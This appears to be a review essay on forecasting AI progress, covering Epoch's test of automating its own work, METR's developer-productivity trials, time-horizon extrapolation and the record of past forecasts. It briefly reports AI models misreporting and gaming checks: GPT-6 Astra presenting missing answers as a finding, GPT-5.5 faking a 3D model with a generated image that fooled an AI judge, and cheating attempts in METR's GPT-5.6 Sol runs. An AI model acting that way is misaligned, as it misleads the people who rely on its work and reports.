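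In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded AI models' results against the standards it sets for employees. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In November, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch's work. None met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest ECI scores.

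The October failures were mostly errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the instructions were more definite.

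The test makes models look worse than they are because Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove tasks once a model can do them, models will always fail most of the tasks that remain. The result shows that the models can't yet replace Epoch's staff, but it doesn't measure how much of the staff's work they can do.

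### How much AI speeds people up

A model that can't finish a job alone may still help someone who can. METR tested this in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

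Those AI tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The programmers' mistaken belief that the tools sped them up still matters, because many claims about AI's usefulness rest on what users report. METR continues to use surveys as a cheap but flawed source of evidence. In the survey it published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and in the value of the work. Someone who writes ten unnecessary reports in the time one used to take is working much faster but adding little value.

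METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and Becker and colleagues consider the data an unreliable guide to AI's true effect.

The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

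Suppose a programmer has four tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, one takes 1 hour and the other three take 9 hours each. The total falls from 40 hours to 28, a saving of 30%. If the programmer keeps the 1-hour task out of the study, the measured saving is only 10%. Becker and colleagues therefore think the true speed-up was probably larger than they measured. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to count the hours spent on each task.

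In METR's November 2026 pilot, people using Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people using Opus 4.6. The pilot avoids both kinds of selection, because nobody could choose the task and nobody had to work without AI. But it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Fable 5 also did better on the freelance projects, where its automation rate was almost four times Opus 4.6's 4.2%, though with different software. A large gain in what a model can finish alone may therefore go with a smaller gain in how fast people work.

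For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. METR also measured progress largely by benchmarks, so the study is weak evidence that benchmark gains lead to useful work.

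### Why high scores can go with little useful work

A benchmark usually gives credit for each question answered correctly, but a client accepts or rejects a whole product. Suppose a project has ten requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. The table shows how often it would meet all ten.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
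| 65% | 1% |
| 69% | 2.5% |
| 86% | 22% |
| 92% | 43% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that meets 65% of the requirements, like the leaders in Epoch's October test, would almost never produce acceptable work. But a rise from 86% to 92%, which would look small on a benchmark, would nearly double the share of acceptable projects. This could partly explain why Fable 5.2 gained so much on the freelance projects and so little on some other tests. The numbers are only illustrative, because real requirements aren't independent or equally hard.

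Work also depends on information that a benchmark either supplies or makes unnecessary. The programmers in METR's first trial knew their projects' history and unwritten standards, but the AI tools lacked this information. In Epoch's test, models had to find the relevant background themselves and infer a house style from examples. An experienced employee may ask what the client meant by an unclear brief, but these models had no one to ask.

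Automatic checks can miss poor quality as well. According to the title of a March 2026 METR note, listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), many code changes that pass SWE-bench would not be merged into the main project. The Center for AI Safety found a similar problem with an AI judge it built for the freelance projects. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, then tried it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%.

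One project shows how such errors can happen. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, which was supposed to show its 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge would have to open the 3D model in the right program to notice, and AI judges are weak at operating such programs. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.90), so it would have been useful for choosing between them. But an employer who relied on its percentages would have expected two or three times as much usable work as the AI models delivered.

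### Is the gap only a delay?

Hong and colleagues expect that as models improve, they will reach the standard for more and more tasks, and people will then hand those tasks over to them. On this view, benchmark results predict useful work that comes later. If that is right, newer models should succeed at the same projects that earlier ones failed.

Gains on tests have carried over to the freelance projects, where the best result rose from 6 projects to 38 and then to 99 in just over a year, with no sign of levelling off. Better software contributed, but a delay between gains on tests and gains on real work would also end that way. The evidence for a delay is weaker for work that depends on judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in November, and no model met Epoch's standard that month. Neither result is part of a long record on an unchanged set of tasks,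 so researchers can't yet tell whether progress on such work is slow or has only just begun.

A delay could also last longer than the recent pace suggests. In the ten-requirement example, raising the share of acceptable projects from 2.5% to 41% means cutting the failure rate on each requirement almost fourfold, from 31% to about 8%. Raising the share from 41% to 90% means cutting the failure rate eightfold, from about 8% to 1%.

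## Can the existing data tell one future trend from another?

A forecaster can predict when AI will reach a milestone by fitting a curve to past scores and extending it. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, suits this method because it has doubled fairly regularly for leading models. One common milestone is a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work.

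Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. Reaching 167 hours would take log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8 doublings. That is about 27 months at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, or 16 months at a later estimate for recent models of one every 4.3 months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the forecast would change a great deal if the true horizon were at either end.

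| Horizon in early 2026 | Doublings needed | At 4.3 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 21 months | 35 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 16 months | 27 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 6 months | 9 months |

These dates run from mid-2026 to about the end of 2028. METR could not have confirmed the earliest ones with its old task suite, because that suite gave no reliable measurements above 16 hours.

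Adding long tasks makes the starting point less uncertain. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, which removes about four months of uncertainty at the faster rate.

An error in the starting horizon moves every forecast date by the same number of months, but the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with each doubling. The two doubling times in the table give forecast dates 10 months apart for a horizon of one working month. For a horizon of 125 working years, a milestone in some forecasts of automated programming, the dates are more than three years apart. Both forecasts assume that the doubling time stays constant.

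### Few models, many of them related

Forecasters usually keep only the models that beat every earlier one, which leaves few data points. METR's original paper mentioned that time horizons might have started doubling faster in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that this rested on six models. Six were too few to establish the change, but METR's later data confirmed it, with horizons doubling about every 3.5 months.

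A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits the past better. A commenter raised this objection to *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post that asks whether a line with one bend fits METR's data better than a straight line. The post allows for this by using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra number. A bend adds two, its date and the new slope. To score better than the straight line, the bent line must reduce the squared errors by 34% if there are 12 AI models, but by only 9% if there are 100. The bent line did score better, even after a random fifth of the models was dropped.

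This criterion treats the models as independent, but companies often release several versions of one pretrained model. If the original is unusually good, all its versions will lie above the trend, and together they can look like a change in the trend's direction. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suspects that METR's study of Anthropic includes versions of the same model. Each of two unreleased models has the same date as a public model and differs from it by only 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's index, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. The second model in such a pair adds little independent evidence.

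The series of best scores over time also combines results from different companies. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist separated them in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. On the ECI, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate stayed the same until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company held the lead after its own speed-up. Combining their results can mislead a forecaster, as an invented example shows.

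| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's best score | 100 | 108 | 116 | 132 | 148 | 164 |
| Company B's best score | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 | 170 |
| Best score overall | 100 | 110 | 120 | 132 | 150 | 170 |
| Gain in the overall best | | 10 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 20 |

Company A doubles its rate of improvement once, after year 2, and company B once, after year 3. Both now improve at a constant rate, and the next yearly gain in the overall best will be 20 again. A forecaster who saw only the last row might expect the gains to keep rising, because they rose from 10 to 20 over several years.

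Nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's speed-up came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which paid off there a year later than at OpenAI. The common explanation is that AI coding agents had begun to accelerate Anthropic's research. The effect of coding agents could keep growing, whereas a late gain from a known method would happen only once. Nostalgebraist describes the data as sparse and noisy, so the timing is suggestive at best.

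### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tests how much the choice of curve matters. It reanalyses METR's results with a Bayesian form of item response theory, which starts from assumptions about plausible values and updates them with the data. METR calculates each model's horizon separately and then fits a line through the horizons, whereas the reanalysis estimates the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend together. It also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

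It fits four curves to the growth of ability. The linear curve corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, with a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). Under the quadratic curve, each doubling is faster than the last. The power law can speed up or slow down, and the saturating curve flattens towards a ceiling. The table gives the average dates, with 95% intervals, at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years.

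| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates for one month are later than in the example above, partly because the reanalysis seems to count a month as about 730 calendar hours rather than 167 working hours. This adds about nine months at the linear curve's rate.

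The four curves' scores for predicting results left out of the fit differ by at most about six points, and their probabilities are about equally accurate. This check removes one result at a time and keeps the others, so it mainly tests how well a curve fills gaps in the past, and a curve that does this perfectly could still be wrong about 2030.

The data count against a gradual slowdown that follows a power law, because the fitted power law speeds up, but they don't count against a ceiling that models have yet to approach. The analysis could not test a fifth curve, which reaches infinity on a definite date, because the estimate for that date barely moved from its starting assumption.

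A METR researcher replied that METR's records go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole period. When the reanalysis was extended to all the data, the curves' scores differed by only about three points. The older models also revealed a bend that every smooth curve fit poorly, so the longer record did not help to choose between them.

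The author warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler later found that uncertainty in those times hardly changes the estimate of the past doubling time. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about how fast horizons have grown without knowing which curve they will follow next.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

The reanalysis also claims that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold. The argument depends on distinguishing two meanings of "80% success". The "typical" chance is a model's chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length. The "marginal" chance is the model's average chance across all tasks of that length, which is the relevant figure for someone about to give the model one of those tasks.

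Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing an average one-hour task. On the usual logistic curve, its chance is 97% on a task two units easier and 35% on one two units harder. If half the one-hour tasks are of each kind, the model completes 66% of them. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it, because a chance of 80% can rise by at most 20 points. If the chance on an average task is 50% instead, the chances on the two kinds are 88% and 12%. These average 50%, so the two meanings (the chance on an average task and the share of tasks completed) agree.

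METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 15 minutes. The reanalysis puts the typical horizon at 21 minutes and the marginal one at 0.8 minutes. Using marginal horizons instead of typical ones makes the forecast dates 10 to 20 months later, depending on the curve.

METR's researcher answered that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every attempt at tasks of a given length, hard and easy alike, without calculating an average difficulty. The researcher compared 80% horizons for a recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 minutes for the marginal one.

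A statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one to use. But the statistician's own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. Many of the human times are researchers' estimates, and the statistician suspected that the reanalysis counted errors in these estimates as real differences in difficulty. That would exaggerate how much the tasks vary in difficulty and shorten the marginal horizon.

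The author conceded that METR does not measure typical success, but did not accept that it measures marginal success. The author also conceded that estimates of 80% horizons currently depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The tenfold claim is therefore weak. But if reasonable methods can put one model's 80% horizon at either 5 minutes or 80 minutes, they differ by four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

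### Epoch's test on later models

A better way to compare curves is to hide the later data and see which curve predicts it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one from WeirdML V2.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. It first fitted the curves to AI models released up to a date in 2024 or early 2025 and measured each curve's errors on later models. It then added one observation to the fit and repeated the test. The main comparison used errors over the following six months. Epoch also selected the AI models in four different ways, partly because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, and its main conclusions held each time.

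Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted those three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves in which progress keeps accelerating did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate of growth.

The test still benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models when no company had released one. Six months is also too short to distinguish the curves that matter for long forecasts. If a horizon doubles in 4.3 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, after six months the horizon will be only about 2% longer than if the doubling time had stayed constant, a difference too small for any current test to detect.

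Epoch found no acceleration in WeirdML scores. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change.

Epoch warns against applying the result to all abilities, because the three accelerating measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming. Companies have deliberately worked on both, and both are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, likewise describes the central question as how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work that is harder to judge. A forecast for a lawyer's or a manager's job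 based on these trends needs evidence that progress carries over to that kind of work.

### Did new tests cause the bend?

The tests changed at about the same time as the models. From 2024 onwards, benchmark builders released many new tests, mostly of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. In Epoch's index, these discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply on average as earlier tests, so the same small difference in ability produces a larger difference in score. If people began testing mainly what reasoning models do best, steady progress could look like acceleration.

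METR's suite may have a similar problem, because it combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%, its score rises by 5 points on one-step tasks but by 25 points on ten-step tasks, from 35% (0.9¹⁰) to 60% (0.95¹⁰). METR's trend bends when models complete about a quarter of the suite, which is roughly where the longer tasks begin.

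This explanation also fits the other measures. WeirdML is a single test with low discrimination, and it showed no bend. The mathematics index, which includes one older, less discriminating benchmark, appears to bend less than the ECI.

Sharper tests alone should not distort the ECI, however, because its formula gives each benchmark its own slope. The index would be distorted only if something else were also true, such as the mix of skills it measures shifting or the benchmarks' curves having different shapes. The objection is stronger against METR's measure, because its formula gives each model one slope for all tasks.

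The separate company records are also evidence against the objection that new tests alone produced the bend. Epoch scored both companies' models on the same scale, so if they had, Anthropic's ECI trend should also have bent in 2024, but it did not. Someone defending the objection could reply that the new tests favoured the skills OpenAI had just trained. Even then, the models had improved at those skills, and the only question would be how general the improvement was.

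The date of the bend is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon in October. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so the April date is either imprecise or reflects some earlier change. A commenter on the METR trend post points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming and may have been trained with a different kind of reinforcement learning. Running models from 2022 to 2026 on one fixed set of new tasks would help separate changes in the models from changes in the tests.

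### A sharper break in OpenAI's loss

Pretraining loss avoids the problem of changing tests because OpenAI measures it on the same code every time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a bent line to the 13 models for which Pachocki published figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Their chart also shows an unreleased model, which they left out of the fit. Techkoll reports that METR now puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

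A forecaster could extend either part of the line, or use the average over the whole four years, a fall in the loss of about 0.05 a year. Pachocki expects new kinds of ability when the loss reaches about 0.70. The table shows how long the loss would take to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at each rate.

| Rate | Fall per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | 0.022 | 33 months |
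| Average since 2022 | 0.05 | 14 months |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months |

The right rate depends on what caused the break. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that publicly known events explain most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. Don't Worry About the Vase also finds that OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again only with GPT-5.3.

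If gw is right, the average rate is a better guide than the recent one, because a company can catch up only once. If AI systems are speeding up the research itself, the recent rate could continue or increase. Alternatively, the small sample of code or a change of tokenizer may have distorted the curve.

According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it was already falling steadily before then. Anthropic had no lost progress to make up, so even a modest speed-up there suggests that catching up is not the whole explanation. The stronger speed-up at OpenAI suggests that catching up is part of the explanation. However, the two companies use different code, so this comparison is rough.

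Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a matching break. METR's researchers say that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that the balance between this skill and prediction has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. If so, the large gains from reasoning between 2024 and 2025 would have raised the indexes while the loss stayed flat, and better pretraining would have raised them in 2026. A forecaster who followed only the indexes would see one steady trend, even though it had two successive causes, and could not assume that a third will arrive in time to continue it.

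### What the causes can add

A forecaster who knows what drives a trend can ask how long each cause will last. Capability depends on the compute used in training and on how efficient the algorithms and data make that training. Growth in compute depends on spending and on how much compute each dollar buys.

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year because spending triples and each dollar buys a third more compute. A $1 billion budget that triples every year reaches $243 billion in five years, so spending cannot grow at that rate for long. If spending stops growing, compute will grow by only a third a year.

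How much that would slow progress depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a much lower figure, 1.9-fold a year, by combining training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with text collections from each year. Over those six years, better data increased efficiency 12-fold and better methods 3.7-fold, for a combined gain of about 44-fold. The next table assumes that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of the product of compute and efficiency.

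| Yearly gain in efficiency | Total yearly growth while spending triples | Total after spending levels off | Remaining rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 24-fold | 8-fold | 65% |
| 1.9-fold | 7.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 46% |

Past scores alone can't show which of these rows is right, because both can produce the same trend as long as spending keeps tripling. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ calculations in their experiments, a tiny fraction of what a leading model needs, and tested the results on fairly easy questions. They also left out reinforcement learning, so their lower figure may not apply to today's models. Kaplan says better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in capability, which favours the first row.

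*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that METR's trend sped up temporarily because companies rapidly increased the compute for reinforcement learning until it was close to the amount for pretraining. Once the two are equal, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for one year, the trend would end up a year ahead of its old path and then continue at the old rate. The post estimates that the eventual lead will be less than a year. Epoch's data from April 2026 still favoured the faster line for reasoning models, so a return to the old rate had not yet shown up.

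AI-assisted research could have the opposite effect, since better models would speed up the development of their successors. METR's tentative estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had about doubled in speed would support this. But dprkay redrew METR's chart with different selections of models and found that the data also fit well with a jump in the score when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Unlike a steeper slope, which adds to the score every month, a jump from a larger model adds to it only once. METR rejected a jump as the sole explanation, but outsiders can't check how much the jump and the steeper slope each contributed because of Anthropic's redactions.

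### One assumption in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures model, from a group of forecasters, combines several of these causes to estimate when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that could take over all the programming at an AI company. Part of the model extends the time-horizon trend until it reaches a chosen length, allowing for AI that speeds up research along the way.

One of its inputs is the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how hard each doubling of the horizon is compared with the one before. Doublings are all equally hard if the factor is 1, get easier if it is below 1, and get harder if it is above 1. According to a METR researcher, changing this factor alone can move the date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. One of the model's developers gets 2035 with a factor of 1 and notes that a high enough factor can delay the date indefinitely.

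A simple calculation shows why the factor matters so much. It starts with a 12-hour horizon that first doubles in 4.3 months, and it leaves out any help from AI.

| Time each doubling takes | To one working month | To 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | 14 months | 34 months |
| The same | 16 months | 62 months |
| 10% more than the last | 19 months | 126 months |

The dates in the three rows differ by five months for the nearer milestone and by more than seven years for the further one. Measurements of horizons up to one working month would be unlikely to distinguish the three trends, because a two-month difference in date corresponds to a horizon only 1.4 times as long, while the upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 12 times the lower end.

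Forecasters therefore have to choose the factor mostly on theoretical grounds. One argument for a value below 1 is that an AI able to do everything people can do would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite. With a constant doubling time, the horizon would never become infinite, so the doublings would have to speed up at some point. The argument doesn't determine the horizon at which this would happen, which could be a week or a century. Forecasters also disagree about how long a horizon an automated coder needs, with suggestions from about 3 to 125 years. Even with a constant doubling time, that range adds about two years to the uncertainty in the forecast if the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and about three years if it doubles every seven.

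## How accurate have past extrapolations been?

Some forecasters extend a measured curve, some collect the judgements of experts or crowds, and some name a date for a broad milestone such as human-level AI. Extending measured curves has been the most accurate method, mostly over a year or two, and naming dates for broad milestones has been the least accurate.

### GPT-4's loss and GPT-4's abilities

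Soon after GPT-4's pretraining began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss by extrapolating from smaller models. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used no results from the GPT-4 run itself. The prediction closely matched the final loss, measured on OpenAI's private code.

Abilities were harder to predict than loss. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and was mostly close. But the forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. In another test, Hindsight Neglect, models judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds at the time, regardless of the outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extending the curve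 would have predicted the wrong direction. The loss forecast also didn't show that a model with GPT-4's loss could reason effectively in written steps. Pachocki matched that ability to that loss only afterwards.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In August 2021, the Berkeley research group that had created MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. The best MATH score was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. In June 2022 a Google model scored 50.3%, close to what they had expected for June 2025. On MMLU, another of the four benchmarks, they expected a best score of 57.1% by June 2022, and the actual result was about 68%.

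The forecasters were somewhat unlucky that Google published its result on the day the forecasts came due, and the website limited how much uncertainty they could express. But the group had also paid a respected forecasting team to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit, and Google's 2022 result was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast.

A trend line would probably have done no better, because MATH was new and few models had been tested on it. The history of other new benchmarks would have been more useful. On LAMBADA, for example, a test of predicting a missing word, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters also learned from the surprise. In mid-2022 the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus predicted the June 2023 scores, and both fell within the range it considered likely.

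A larger tournament in 2022 asked 169 people about risks to humanity, including AI. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

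| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Events with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happen. All four outcomes also depended on the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. The experts may also have done better on MATH simply because more of them had heard about Google's result, which came out around the time of the first round.

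The participants didn't underestimate technological progress in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50.

### METR's trend after March 2025

METR's original paper, first titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at about 50 minutes. The table projects forward from that model at two rates, doubling every seven months (the paper's main estimate) and doubling every four months (the middle of the range it suggested for 2024).

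| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast, 7-month doubling | Forecast, 4-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 1.4 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.5 | 2.6 hours | 6.1 hours | 12 hours |

The three forecasts from the seven-month trend were too low by factors of 1.6, 2.4 and 4.6. The first two fell within METR's wide confidence intervals, but the third did not. All three forecasts from the faster trend fell within the intervals. An exponential had fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than the straight line and hyperbola METR also tried. It was therefore a reasonable choice of curve, but the average growth rate over six years predicted the following year poorly.

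Part of the apparent speed-up came from a change of tasks. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR also revised some published results. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) notes that METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then corrected this to 12. A forecast of 14 hours that looked nearly perfect in February would therefore have looked somewhat high by March.

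### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would exceed 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at the time, about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra chose a higher figure because progress might have sped up recently.

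Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. On 5 March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. To grow from 12 hours in February to 100 at the end of the year, the horizon would have to double about every 3.5 months. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach only about 35 hours, still well above the original forecast.

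Cotra also relied on evidence other than the uncertain 12-hour estimate. Of the 19 software tasks in the suite estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, but only four reliably. AI agents had also written a C compiler, a well-specified job that would take a person weeks or months.

Cotra also questioned whether time horizons are still meaningful at that length. Several people can usefully divide a month-long project in a way they can't divide fixing one bug. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Tom Cunningham of METR has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team, rather than one person, would need.

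We may not be able to tell whether either forecast was right. METR (2026) reported that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. According to R&D World, the horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The first figure is below Cotra's original range of 15 to 40 hours, and the other two are above it. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. Kinniment and colleagues also warned, in the title of METR's November update, that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

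In January Cotra had also predicted ten specific milestones, giving half of them an 80% chance of being reached in 2026 and the other half a 20% chance. By August, AI had solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game, but was nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra estimated that the milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted. But Cotra had chosen them partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

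### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

Survey respondents, as a group, made a similar mistake when forecasting what the best benchmark scores would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the forecasts of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. The starting scores in the table include o3's results where available.

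| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact, two were too low, and one, for SWE-bench Verified, was too high. Faulty tasks may partly explain that miss, since OpenAI's later audit implied that the highest legitimate score was about 84%. Epoch doubted this explanation, partly because models had collectively solved 87% of the tasks, though they may have memorized some of the solutions. Faulty tasks can't explain the miss in *AI 2027*, because 74.5% was well below even the 84% limit.

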